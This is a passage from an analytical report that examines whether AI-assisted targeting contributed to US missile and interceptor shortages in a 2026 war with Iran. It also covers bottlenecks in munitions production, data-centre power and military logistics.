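| Korea | Supplies of 4.2-inch mortars, hand grenades and 155 mm howitzers | Rationed ammunition in 1952 |
| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | Fighters, 105 mm ammunition and Maverick missiles, sent to Israel | Left one American F-4 squadron without aircraft |
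| Kosovo, 1999 | Tomahawks and air-launched cruise missiles | Converted nuclear cruise missiles to carry ordinary warheads |
| Afghanistan, from 2001 | JDAM guidance kits | Tried to triple production and moved kits between commands |
| Islamic State campaign, from 2014 | JDAM guidance kits | Raised production again and moved kits between commands |

In Korea the Army ordered units to fire less, to "bridge the gap between the decreasing stockpile and new production". That gap arose without fast targeting, because the Army used ammunition faster than factories made it.

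The Kosovo case is the closest to 2026, because Tomahawk supplies came under strain even though people chose the targets without machine learning. The JDAM shortages are the table's best sign of a rebound. The kits made bombing cheap and accurate in any weather, so air forces came to rely on them, and stocks ran low in two separate wars. Both shortages began before Project Maven. These cases don't rule out a contribution from AI in Iran, but they show that shortages can occur without it.

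### The strongest case that AI mattered

The most persuasive argument that faster targeting caused the shortages concerns timing. Long-range missiles are most useful at the start of a war, before a force has destroyed enough air defences for its aircraft to fly close to their targets. If AI lets planners strike more targets in those first days, more of the strikes may need scarce missiles.

Speed alone would not raise total missile use, though. If it takes 400 missiles to open the way for aircraft, a force that fires 100 a day finishes in four days and one that fires 50 a day finishes in eight, but both use 400. Use rises only if the faster force also fires missiles at targets it would otherwise have left for bombers. If AI supplied 50 such targets a day for four days, and the force fired one missile at each, it would use 200 more missiles.

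The campaign in Iran used long-range missiles quickly at first. FPRI counts 375 Tomahawks in the first 96 hours, or about 94 a day. If the campaign used about 1,000 in total, the other 625 were fired over the next five weeks at about 18 a day, roughly a fifth of the opening rate. Nearly two thirds of the Tomahawks were therefore fired after the opening, and speed on the first day doesn't explain much of that later use.

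A second argument is that speed produces longer target lists. Harding (2026) reports in *AI at war in Iran* that there were 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, about 500 a day, compared with an average of about 340 a day for the whole campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or even days to seconds. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at RUSI, said the faster tempo put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly".

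If Sylvia is right, AI creates some of the demand it serves. An officer whose staff can produce a new list in minutes has to explain why aircraft are waiting, and the easiest answer is to approve more targets. This would be a rebound effect in the use of both targeting staff and weapons. Most of the extra weapons used would probably be bombs, which the United States has plenty of. But the rebound might also prolong a campaign, and each extra day brings more incoming missiles and uses more interceptors.

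The broadest version of the argument is that faster targeting made leaders more willing to fight. Conetta thinks precise weapons make governments readier to go to war, and Steckler warns that careless use of autonomous weapons could do the same. If confidence in rapid targeting made an attack on Iran more attractive to American and Israeli leaders, AI would be a partial cause of all the war's missile use, including interceptors. But there were many other reasons to attack, and the two governments had already fought Iran in June 2025. The records that could show whether targeting speed influenced the decision remain secret.

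AI may also have saved some scarce missiles. Maven's ranking of aircraft and launchers could help an officer notice that a nearby aircraft with a guided bomb could be used instead of a JASSM. Finding air defences faster would let pilots switch to bombs sooner. These savings are as hard to measure as the extra missile use.

Among the weapons in short supply, faster targeting most plausibly increased the use of Tomahawks and JASSMs, probably by hundreds of missiles rather than thousands. It affected Patriot and THAAD use indirectly and could have either increased or reduced it. Faster targeting probably did not turn adequate stocks into a shortage, except perhaps for the Tomahawk.

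### The records that would settle it

Outsiders have little data on weapon use. POGO's *The American Military's Center of Gravity* explains that staff at the Washington watchdog group had to estimate it from open sources and the limited information that Central Command released. The Pentagon's own records may also have gaps. According to John, GAO found that the department did not regularly check its munitions database against the inventories of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

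Four kinds of record would do most to answer the question.

- The weapon and date for each target struck. If most Tomahawks and JASSMs went to air defences and command centres, AI's extra targets probably took few of them.
- The date on which each target first entered a database, and whether an analyst or a model proposed it. Missiles fired at sites that analysts had listed before 2017 can't owe their target to Maven. A large share going to targets that software had first proposed during the war would be strong evidence that AI drained the stockpile.
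- Daily counts of incoming missiles and of interceptors fired, by battery, with notes on which radars were working. These would separate the size of Iran's attacks from firing policy and lost sensors.
- The forecast of weapon use in the war plan. If planners expected to fire about 1,000 Tomahawks before they knew how fast Maven would run, its speed added little.

Even complete records would not show how the war would have gone without Maven. To estimate that, the Pentagon could give two planning teams the same intelligence from February 2026, let only one use Maven, and ask each to plan the first two weeks of the war. Comparing the targets and the missiles each plan calls for would give the first direct measurement of AI's effect on weapon use.

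## Why does weapons production respond so slowly?

The Pentagon requested 3,203 Patriot interceptors in its 2027 budget, more than nine times as many as the year before. Park expects the first of them in May 2029 and writes that "the problem today isn't money; it's time." Suppliers and decades of small, irregular orders account for much of the delay, and extra money can fix these problems only slowly.

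### Three production rates

The Pentagon's budget documents give three rates for each weapon.

- The minimum sustaining rate is the lowest output that keeps a production line running continuously.
- The economical rate is what the factory makes with one eight-hour shift a day, five days a week.
- The maximum rate is what it makes with several shifts and the tooling it already has.

Raising production from the economical rate to the maximum rate is slow and expensive because a company has to hire people and get more parts. Going beyond the maximum requires new buildings and machines.

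| Weapon | Recent output per year | Target per year | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (PAC-3 MSE, the latest version) | About 650 | 2,000 | Threefold |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 | Fourfold |
| Tomahawk | Under 200 | Over 1,000 | More than fivefold |

THAAD production is already at its maximum rate, so Lockheed Martin can't go from 96 to 400 interceptors a year without new facilities and tooling. Tomahawk output is low because the Pentagon ordered so few for a decade. Until recently, the factory could have built more than the Pentagon ordered.

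The limit on Patriot production is less clear. In May 2026, Park put the maximum rate with existing tooling at 2,000 missiles a year. In August, CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* reported that the Pentagon expects to have that capacity by 2030. If both are right, Lockheed already has most of the machines it needs for final assembly, and the four-year wait is mainly for people and parts.

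### How long an order takes

Lead time here is the time between Congress providing money and the missiles arriving. Park divides it into three parts and estimates each for the JASSMs in the 2027 budget. The dates below assume the money was available when the fiscal year began on 1 October 2026.

| Stage | Length | Ends around |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating and signing the contract | 6 months | April 2027 |
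| From the contract to the first missile | 36 months | April 2030 |
| From the first missile to the last | 11 months | March 2031 |

An order that the Pentagon places because of the Iran war will therefore finish arriving about five years after the war began. JASSM stocks should recover much sooner because older orders are already arriving.

The contract stage is the easiest to shorten. In May 2022 the Pentagon wanted to replace the Stingers (shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles) it had given to Ukraine. According to Loidolt, it ordered replacements within 20 days of receiving the money. The Pentagon and the manufacturer later estimated that the replacements would not arrive until at least mid-2026.

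Congress can also lengthen this stage. When it hasn't passed a full budget, the Pentagon works under a temporary one, which restricts increases in munitions production. GAO found that the Pentagon had worked under a temporary budget in 37 of the last 49 fiscal years.

Most of the time goes on making the missile. Each PAC-3 MSE has hundreds of components and takes about two years to make, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Critical rayon shortage threatens US Patriot missile production*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*. A long build time doesn't limit how many missiles a factory finishes each year, as long as enough of them are under way at once:

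missiles in progress = yearly output × years to make each one

When production runs at 650 Patriot missiles a year, about 1,300 are in progress at any time. At 2,000 a year, 4,000 would have to be in progress. Lockheed and its suppliers therefore have to commit parts and labour to another 2,700 missiles before the Pentagon receives the full increase.

### Replacing 1,500 Patriots

The American half of Patriot missile output is now 325 a year, so replacing 1,500 of the missiles used against Iran would take about 4.6 years. If total output rose to 2,000 a year, the American half would be 1,000, and replacement would take a year and a half.

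Any increase in output will be gradual. If output rises by the same amount each year, from 650 in 2026 to 2,000 in 2030, the American half is about 490 in 2027, 660 in 2028 and 830 in 2029. The American total from the start of 2027 then passes 1,500 around the end of May 2029. Park reached a similar date, mid-2029 or later, by working from orders and delivery schedules. If output stays at 650, the American total doesn't reach 1,500 until August 2031.

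Going from about 800 Patriot interceptors to Ruhe and Cicurel's target of 4,200 would take more than ten years if 325 were produced a year, and more than three years if 1,000 were.

The Pentagon could also take more than half. If it kept all 650 interceptors a year, it would replace 1,500 in 2.3 years, but Ukraine and 17 other countries also use the Patriot. Allies and partners have bought nearly 1,900 of the latest version since 2020.

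### Rocket motors and the companies behind them

Interceptors use solid rocket motors. The number of American companies making them fell from six in 1995 to two in 2017, according to figures from the defence software firm Govini cited in Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch*. Northrop Grumman and L3Harris now own the two remaining companies.

Both motor makers depend on a few of the same small suppliers. Only one American company, AMPAC, makes ammonium perchlorate, a key propellant ingredient. Some nozzles take seven to ten months to arrive, and propellants can take a year. In October 2025 an explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems in Tennessee killed 16 people. The company supplied explosive materials to Northrop, L3Harris's motor business and Nammo, a Norwegian firm that makes motors for some American weapons.

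Replacing a lost supplier is slow because the new material must be tested. In 2025 Nammo learned that the only maker of one of its propellant ingredients was closing. A propellant has 10 to 12 ingredients, and their proportions determine how strong it is and how fast it burns. Changing even the aluminium powder means testing and approving the propellant again, then possibly the motor, then possibly the missile. Helicon, a small company, wants to become the second supplier of a binder used in most rocket motors. It expects to need 18 months to two years after it gets funding before it can deliver, and in early 2026 it was still waiting for a promised $15 million from the Pentagon.

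A bottleneck can be far down the supply chain, as with the nozzles of Patriot missiles. The nozzle lining, which has to withstand the exhaust, is made of carbonised rayon. A Czech factory makes the thread, ArianeGroup in France turns it into carbon fabric, and Park Aerospace in Kansas coats the fabric with resin. Park is the only certified supplier of the coated fabric for the missile. When a Pentagon official asked Park for more, the company went to ArianeGroup, which said its own supply was limited.

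Park Aerospace has pledged $5 million towards a new French production line, which should start in 2028 but won't meet all American demand, and another $25 million towards an American plant that should open around 2030. Lockheed's contract to triple Patriot output by 2030 is worth up to $58.6 billion. Lockheed can't finish more motors than it has nozzles for, so a project that needs $30 million from Park, a small Kansas company, could hold up one of the Pentagon's largest missile contracts.

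New motor makers such as Anduril, Ursa Major and X-Bow may help less than their number suggests. Chris Kubasik, the head of L3Harris, says they will call the same suppliers and "just have to get to the back of the line". He has an interest in discouraging competitors, and Govini sells the kind of analysis that it says the Pentagon lacks. But Fabian Hoffmann, a missile analyst without that interest, makes a similar point in *Slow Burn* (2026), where he writes that the new companies' value depends on how soon they qualify their motors and whose parts they use.

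Money spent at the right point in the supply chain can raise output quickly. L3Harris paid for tooling at a supplier of motor cases, and the supplier's monthly output rose by 1,000%. Similar help raised an insulated-nozzle supplier's capacity by 350%. These are the company's own figures, and it didn't say how many more motors it finished as a result. If cases were not the slowest step, the extra cases would have piled up.

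### Lines that went cold

The Stinger took so long because the United States hadn't bought one for 18 years. Parts of the missile's seeker were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them. Workers assemble Stingers by hand, and most of those who knew how had retired. Production had started and stopped seven times for foreign customers, some of whom supplied the rare parts themselves.

Loidolt compared the Stinger with three other weapons that the United States sent to Ukraine. Output of the Patriot PAC-3 MSE doubled between 2022 and 2024, although it is a much more complicated missile than the Stinger. Output of the Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, rose by only 14%, although the manufacturer had hoped to double it and the Pentagon spent $78 million on improving its production. Before 2022, the Javelin line needed American and foreign orders combined just to reach its minimum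 sustaining rate.

Loidolt concludes that orders placed before the war, rather than money spent after it began, decided which weapons could be produced faster. Regular orders keep suppliers in business and give managers a chance to find the weak points. Four weapons are a small sample, and he says they aren't perfectly comparable. But his explanation fits the missiles used against Iran, where steady past orders went with early recovery.

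Companies also let test equipment go between wars because it is expensive to keep idle. New equipment takes a long time to build, so a factory that adds workers may still have to queue its missiles for testing. Late test failures can add further delay. Brian Shore, the head of Park Aerospace, said that a material can do well for two years, then fail the last test and force everyone to start over.

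### The 155 mm shell

Production of 155 mm artillery shells should have been easier to expand than missile production, because a shell has no seeker or rocket motor and armies have used 155 mm shells for a century. American plants made about 14,000 a month before the expansion that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Pentagon set a goal of 100,000 a month by October 2025, but its inspector general found that output had reached only 36,000 by March 2026 (quoted in Altman, 2026, *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*).

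Since the invasion, the United States has given away, sold or fired in training more than 3.6 million shells. Replacing them would take more than eight years at 36,000 a month and three years at 100,000, even if nobody used any in the meantime.

One set of factories forges the metal body of the shell, and another fills it with explosive and packs it. The inspector general called metal parts "the limiting factor", according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026). A new plant in Mesquite, Texas, was supposed to supply 30,000 of them a month but had not made any that met the specifications.

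The Army gave the work to General Dynamics without competition, starting in November 2022. The company already made shell bodies in Scranton, Pennsylvania, and could have copied that plant. Instead, it proposed machines from the Turkish firm Repkon, because Repkon had a production line ready to sell. That line was designed for an older shell, the M107, which uses a different steel. It had never made the M795, the slightly longer and heavier shell that the Army wanted. The Army ordered three lines before anyone had shown that one would work, and its officials later described the project as "high-risk, high-reward".

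The plant opened in May 2024. Former workers told ProPublica that robot arms caught fire, that staff hit the presses with sledgehammers to keep them going and that nearly every shell still came out defective. General Dynamics missed eight deadlines, and in August 2025 the Army halted two of the three lines. The Army told ProPublica that the failure had cost $533 million, while CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* (2026) puts the cost at $469 million. General Dynamics says ProPublica misrepresented events, and it told the inspector general that it had met or exceeded requirements.

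General Dynamics is now spending $200 million of its own money and replacing most of the Turkish machines with conventional ones like those in Scranton. It expects to be in production in 2027, and the Army plans on 20,000 shells a month.

| Stage | Expected capacity per month |
|---|---|
| Metal parts from the three working plants | 71,000 |
| Metal parts if Mesquite also makes 20,000 | 91,000 |
| Filling and packing, by December 2027 | 140,000 |

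Even if the restart succeeds, the United States will be 9,000 shells a month short of its goal. The 140,000 figure covers only filling and packing, so it is not a forecast of finished shells. The Army has built new plants for this work in Kansas and Arkansas, and the Kansas plant will eventually handle 12,000 shells a month, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*. The extra capacity will not increase output until there are more metal bodies to fill.

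Officials also disagree about current production. In February 2026 the Army's acquisition chief, Brent Ingraham, said the Army could make 56,000 shells a month (Breaking Defense, 2026). He may have meant capacity, while the inspector general counted output.

Mesquite was an extreme case, but expansion at the older plants worked reasonably well, since output more than doubled without Mesquite. Other American ammunition projects have done as badly as Mesquite. Peck (2026) reports in *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell* that a contractor has delivered 1.5% of the tank rounds due between 2021 and 2026. Making more shells may also expose another limit, because the government has only one plant for howitzer barrels. Peck (2026) reports in *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* that the Pentagon is concerned the plant can't keep up.

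### Nobody in charge of the total

The Army expanded shell production in response to shortages that shipments abroad had made worse, rather than basing the expansion on the Pentagon's total munitions requirement. GAO's *DOD Munitions*, published on 19 November 2026, cites this as an example of what happens without an overarching plan, which the auditors found was missing.

Officials told GAO that without a plan the services can end up reacting to world events. GAO warns that this could also lead the Pentagon to invest in munitions it will have too many of. No office is responsible for directing the effort to improve stockpiles and checking its results, and officials from every service said that a plan and a leader could help. The Pentagon largely agreed with GAO's recommendations (Lawrence, 2026, *The military lacks an 'overarching plan' to improve munition stockpiles*).

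Priorities may already be shifting again. A former Army official told ProPublica that ordinary ammunition was "back on the back burner" because everything was now about interceptors and missiles.

### Why companies wait

A missile factory is expensive and hard to use for anything else. It has one main buyer, whose orders rise in wars and fall afterwards. Officials now concede that the Pentagon's short contracts left companies unsure whether orders would continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*.

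Suppose, ignoring interest, that a new production line costs $500 million and earns $100 million a year while orders last. Orders will continue for either ten years or three, with even odds, and the company can find out which by waiting a year.

| Choice | If orders last ten years | If orders last three years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +$500m | −$200m | +$150m |
| Wait a year, then build only if orders will last | +$400m | 0 | +$200m |
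| Build now, with five years of orders guaranteed | +$500m | 0 | +$250m |

Building now is profitable on average, but the company does better to wait because that avoids a loss if orders stop. Waiting is sensible for the company, but it delays the country's missiles by a year. If suppliers also wait for firm orders, the delays add up. A guarantee of five years' orders makes it worth building at once, and costs the Pentagon extra only if the Pentagon would otherwise have stopped buying.

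The Pentagon is trying to provide such a guarantee through new framework agreements that run for up to seven years. In return, companies promise to invest. Lockheed has committed more than $9 billion, and L3Harris more than $1 billion for a rocket motor site in Virginia. Capital spending at the listed companies that signed was 31% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, although some of that went into civilian business.

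A framework agreement includes no funding, however. Congress has to provide the money, and then the Pentagon has to sign contracts. Between June and August 2026, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $58.6 billion for Patriots, up to $35 billion for THAAD and $22.9 billion for Tomahawks. In August, CSIS noted that 92% of the Patriots in the 2027 request depended on a separate spending bill that Congress might not pass. Without that bill, the order would shrink from 3,203 to 267, fewer than the 341 requested for 2026.

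If Congress funds the 2027 request, which raises missile funding by 188%, orders will far exceed what industry can produce, according to analysts quoted in Breaking Defense's *The Pentagon wants a 188 percent bump for missile procurement* (2026). The 857 THAAD interceptors requested would take nearly nine years to build at 96 a year and about two years at 400. Analysts expect the Pentagon to spread the money over several years, which would at least give companies steadier demand.

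To save time, the Pentagon let Lockheed begin work on THAAD and most of the Patriot contract before they had agreed on a final price. It used the same kind of contract at Mesquite. The risk is smaller with THAAD and Patriot because Lockheed already makes both missiles in quantity, so taxpayers are more likely to pay a high price than to fund a factory that produces nothing.

### Why drone output grew faster

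Ukrainian officials say their country makes millions of drones a year. The United States started later. Its Drone Dominance Program, which began in December 2025 with $1.1 billion, aims to field about 340,000 small drones by the end of 2027, or roughly $3,200 per drone if all the money goes to buying them.

Small drones avoid most of the obstacles that slow missile production. Their motors, batteries, cameras and chips resemble parts that civilian factories already make in huge numbers, so suppliers do not depend on military orders alone. They also need far less testing. Ukraine could accept that most of its cheap first-person-view drones missed, but no commander could accept that failure rate from a Patriot missile defending a city. Drone makers can also swap a part without restarting years of approval.

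Build time also affects how quickly production can respond. If a drone takes a week to build, producing a million a year requires only about 19,000 in progress at once. A manufacturer can try a new design, see it fail and change it many times in the two years it takes to make one Patriot.

Some companies are applying the same approach to larger weapons. *Defense startups raid auto and fracking sectors for parts* (Stone, 2026) describes firms using car chips and fracking pipe. CFR's *How to Reshape U.S. Defense Production to Counter China* argues that cheap, precise weapons can reach large-scale production within two years because they have simpler designs and use commercial manufacturing. Anduril signed an agreement in May 2026 to make low-cost cruise missiles and is due to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027. The Tomahawk takes 34 months from contract to first delivery.

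Anduril's 1,000 missiles are still only planned, and the schedule could slip, as Mesquite's did. Cheap cruise missiles could replace Tomahawks on some missions if they perform well, but small drones can't stop ballistic missiles. To stop those, the United States and its allies still depend on the interceptors whose nozzles need French rayon.

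## Do energy and transport become the next limit?

AI that finds targets runs on servers, which need chips, buildings and electricity. The weapons that planners choose with its help still have to reach a launcher and then the target. Computing or transport could therefore limit a force even if its factories made enough missiles.

### Computing for Maven

On the busiest day of the 38-day air campaign against Iran, users of the Maven Smart System used about 20 billion tokens, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. The Pentagon said peak daily use had risen by 4,425%, or about 45-fold, which implies an earlier peak of roughly 440 million tokens. Classified use of Maven as a whole rose by only 89%, so most of the surge probably came from people giving the language models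 more to do.

A heavy civilian user uses up to 250,000 tokens a day, so the peak was equivalent to 80,000 such users. It was also equivalent to nearly 60 million tokens for each of the roughly 340 targets American forces struck on an average day, although staff used Maven for much else, including summarising reports and building small applications. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put usage at nearly 2 billion tokens a day in his sworn declaration, but C4ISRNET reports that he counted only the top-secret network.

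Stanley told a conference that the adversary was no longer his main worry. "My biggest fear is, can we keep up?" he said, referring to the growing demand for computing.

Stanley's fear was about the future, and he mentioned no strike that had to wait for computing. If use really rose 45-fold during the campaign, the Pentagon must have had spare servers or taken them from other work.

Electricity was an even less likely limit. Suppose an exchange of 500 tokens uses 0.4 watt-hours. Twenty billion tokens would then need 16 megawatt-hours a day, a steady load of about 0.7 megawatts. If long chains of reasoning made the true figure a hundred times higher, the load would be 67 megawatts. Maven's computer vision would add to this, but a single large AI data centre uses several hundred megawatts, mostly to train new models and serve other customers.

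### The turbines at Southaven

Stanley's declaration, with its count of munitions used on Iran, ended up in a pollution case because xAI had not waited for the electricity grid. The company bought a warehouse in Memphis in February 2025 and had a data centre, Colossus 2, running there by January 2026, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* in the industry newsletter Measured AI. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) explains that a data centre normally takes two or three years to build, and a high-voltage line or substation about twice as long.

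xAI put gas turbines on trailers in Southaven, just across the Mississippi border, and ran the data centre from those. It started with 18 in the summer of 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). They are a stopgap until xAI finishes a permanent plant of about 1.2 gigawatts, due in early 2027.

Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that the turbines needed no air permit, because they were mobile and each would stay for less than a year. In its April 2026 complaint, the NAACP said that 27 of them could emit over 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. It is seeking pollution controls, fines and a court order to stop xAI from running the turbines without permits.

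A shutdown would cut off the data centre's power. To get the case dismissed on those grounds, the Justice Department had to show that the military depended on the data centre's computing, and Stanley's declaration linked xAI's Grok model to Maven. The Pentagon was also short of suppliers. According to eWeek, the government had ended its contracts with Anthropic in late February and was turning to Google, OpenAI and xAI.

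One step in the argument is weak because xAI could probably have protected military work from a partial loss of power by cutting off some tenants, at a cost to itself. Measured AI reports that xAI rents more than half of its Memphis-area computing to other companies.

On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case, and on 30 October she rejected xAI's. She ruled that the turbines did not qualify as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The government had already appealed over its request to join the case. In a brief supporting that appeal, xAI wrote that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

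The money at stake helps explain why xAI didn't wait. The maximum fine is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $3.4 million a day if each of the 27 turbines counted as one violation. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, for computing in xAI's buildings, one of which has grid power.

### What holds up new data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In April 2026, it projected in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. It raised this projection to about 1,000 in November, Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

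The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres took about 1.7% of the total. Their share would be only about 3% in 2030. A worldwide electricity shortage is therefore unlikely to stop AI. The difficulty is delivering a lot of power to a few places quickly. O'Sullivan writes that in several large markets, the data centres companies have announced would need more power than the whole local system now uses at its peak, though many of them will never open.

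Kauf (2026) lists six bottlenecks in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA. The figure below for projects in the queue comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The rest comes from O'Sullivan, the IEA's April report and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

| Bottleneck | What it is for | Sign of scarcity |
|---|---|---|
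| Grid connections | Drawing power from the network | Over 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting worldwide |
| Transmission lines | Carrying power to the area | About twice the building time of a data centre |
| Transformers | Changing the voltage | Tighter supply over the past year |
| Gas turbines | Generating power | Orders up 70% in 2025 |
| Memory chips | Feeding data to AI processors | Shortage likely to last until at least the end of 2027 |
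| Advanced packaging | Joining processors and memory in one unit | Tighter supply of advanced chips |

Companies that avoid one of these bottlenecks often run into another. Developers in the United States plan 47 gigawatts of gas power at data-centre sites, but only about a fifth of the projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA calculates that a site without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines, which are scarce.

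Better efficiency has not reduced total demand. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but AI agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Some of that increase is a rebound effect, in which better efficiency leads to more use, and some comes from new users, whose number tripled in a year at the major model providers.

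### Electricity grids as a test case

Grids are a fairly clean test of whether faster analysis produces faster results. Before connecting a large customer, engineers study whether existing lines and substations can carry the extra load. If not, someone has to build more.

Suppose a study takes one year and a new substation five, and AI cuts the study to a week. A project that needs the substation gets power after about five years instead of six. A project that needs no construction gets power almost a year sooner, as long as the contract and approvals are ready in time. The benefit of AI therefore depends on how many projects in the queue need construction. If most do, faster studies mainly produce a longer list of approved projects waiting for transformers.

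Many projects in the queue may need less construction than its size implies. The IEA estimates that better use of existing lines and rules that allow more flexible connections could, in the near term, let in up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts waiting. The 1,600 gigawatts include wind, solar and storage projects as well as data centres.

Data-centre operators also request much more capacity than they use on average. The projected increase from 485 to 1,000 terawatt-hours is equivalent to about 59 gigawatts running around the clock, but O'Sullivan's summary of the November outlook gives 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by 2030. Part of the gap exists because operators fill their buildings gradually and often request larger connections than they need.

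xAI's first data centre, Colossus 1, shows how a flexible connection works. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power supplier, approved 150 megawatts for it in November 2024, and the power was on by May 2025, less than a year after xAI had asked. xAI built the new substation and agreed to cut its demand by 50% to 80% when the grid was under strain. The cuts add up to between 24 and 96 hours a year, so the grid has to find room for the full load about 99% of the time. Measured AI credits the agreement to cut demand for the speed, and it does not mention AI. The substation also went up far faster than O'Sullivan's general figure would suggest, so that figure is a poor guide to any one site.

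The IEA's April summary says AI can help grid operators spot failing equipment and get more out of existing lines, but gives no example of a new connection that entered service sooner because of it. In the agency's survey of energy companies, the largest barrier to using AI was a lack of digital skills. Poor data is another barrier, since open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. The evidence that equipment and construction cause delays is much stronger than the evidence that AI shortens the wait for power, which still rests mostly on what AI could do.

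### Aircraft and tankers

As with the grid, planners can make better use of the transport they have, but only up to the limit set by the number of aircraft, ships and crews. Consider a hypothetical force with 100 strike aircraft. Each flies for six hours and then spends ten on the ground for fuel, repairs and new weapons, so it flies 1.5 times a day. On each flight, it hits two targets and refuels twice in the air. The force also has 30 tanker aircraft, and each can carry out eight refuelings a day.

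| Step | Capacity per day | Targets this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | 5,000 targets | 5,000 |
| Strike aircraft | 150 flights | 300 |
| Tankers | 240 refuellings, enough for 120 flights | 240 |

This force strikes 240 targets a day however many it finds. If better scheduling let each tanker do ten refuellings a day instead of eight, the force could strike 300, and strike aircraft would become the limit. If its bases were close enough for two-hour flights without refuelling, it could strike 400.

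The steady pace of strikes on Iran after the first day fits a limit of this kind, but it fits a deliberate plan equally well. The first day's total of more than 1,000 does not rule out a limit on flights, because a force can build up a reserve of rested crews, serviced aircraft and full missile launchers before a war and use it up in the opening attack.

The claim that aircraft or tankers limited the strikes on Iran is plausible but unproven. Without daily records of flights, rejected tanker requests and aircraft waiting for repair, outsiders can't tell whether planners reached a limit or flew as many missions as they intended.

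### Ships and weapons in the wrong place

Each destroyer or cruiser carries 10 to 61 Tomahawks, so firing 1,000 would use up the supply on 17 to 100 ships, although submarines fired some of them. Ships have to return to port to reload, which could explain why launches fell sharply after the first four days.

The switch to bombs explains the fall in Tomahawk use better than a shortage of loaded ships does. Such a shortage would not have affected the JASSM, which aircraft carry, but its use fell too. Reloading could still matter in a longer war against a navy, where ships would need their missiles for weeks.

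Moving weapons between regions seems to have worked. The extended-range JASSMs that the Pentagon sent to the Middle East arrived in time for its bombers to use them, so the main drawback of the move was that it left fewer missiles for other regions. More cargo aircraft could have moved the missiles sooner but would not have increased the total number.

Artillery is more exposed to transport limits because its ammunition is heavy and guns use a lot of it. A battery that receives 300 shells every three days can fire 100 a day on average. If faster targeting lets it fire 300 in a day, it will have none for the next two unless trucks come more often. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that faster targeting means artillery units "will run out of ammunition quickly" without faster resupply. They propose software to address this problem but don't report a case of such a shortage. The air campaign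 against Iran could not have provided one, since it used almost no artillery.

### What AI has gained in logistics

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide artillery resupply into four steps. Staff forecast how much ammunition units will need, collect reports of what each has left, place an order and plan its delivery. The reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and people coordinate much of the rest by voice, email and chat. Maven already holds the list of planned targets that the forecast needs. With data on stocks, trucks and road conditions, it could keep a draft order ready for an officer to approve. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the system they propose does not exist yet, though the Army is developing parts of it.

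They see a similar opportunity in the 72-hour air planning cycle. Planners often have to start again when a combination of weapon, aircraft, crew and tanker doesn't work. Delivery companies such as FedEx solve this kind of problem with routing software. The Air Force has some digital planning tools, but the researchers found none that manages the whole cycle.

Faster planning would mostly improve which targets a force hits first. By one eyewitness account, General Tommy Franks, the American commander in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was repeatedly frustrated that a couple of dozen newly urgent targets had to wait three or four days. A few aircraft stand by for sudden targets, but too few to take on dozens at once. Faster planning would have let Franks replace less important targets with urgent ones without adding flights. It would add flights only if the old schedule was leaving aircraft or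 tankers idle.

The US Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes military supplies, cites more than 200 uses for AI and 55 models in various stages of deployment, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*. These numbers show how widely the agency is trying AI, but the paper gives no figures for days saved, parts delivered or aircraft kept flying. Outcome figures are also missing for maintenance prediction, in which software estimates when a part will fail so that mechanics can replace it beforehand. A convincing test would compare the share of aircraft ready to fly in similar squadrons with and without the software over the same months.

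Even a proven gain in maintenance might not produce more strikes. In the hypothetical force, cutting each strike aircraft's time on the ground from ten hours to eight would allow 171 flights a day instead of 150. The tankers could refuel only 120 of those flights, so the force would still strike 240 targets a day unless the software also kept more tankers in the air.

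## Do AI-generated ideas outrun laboratories and clinical trials?

Like an air force with too few tankers, a laboratory can handle only so many cases a year, however many its software finds. Much of research is a search in which scientists propose candidates, such as molecules that might become drugs, and test them until one works. The output of the search is

discoveries per year = experiments per year × success rate

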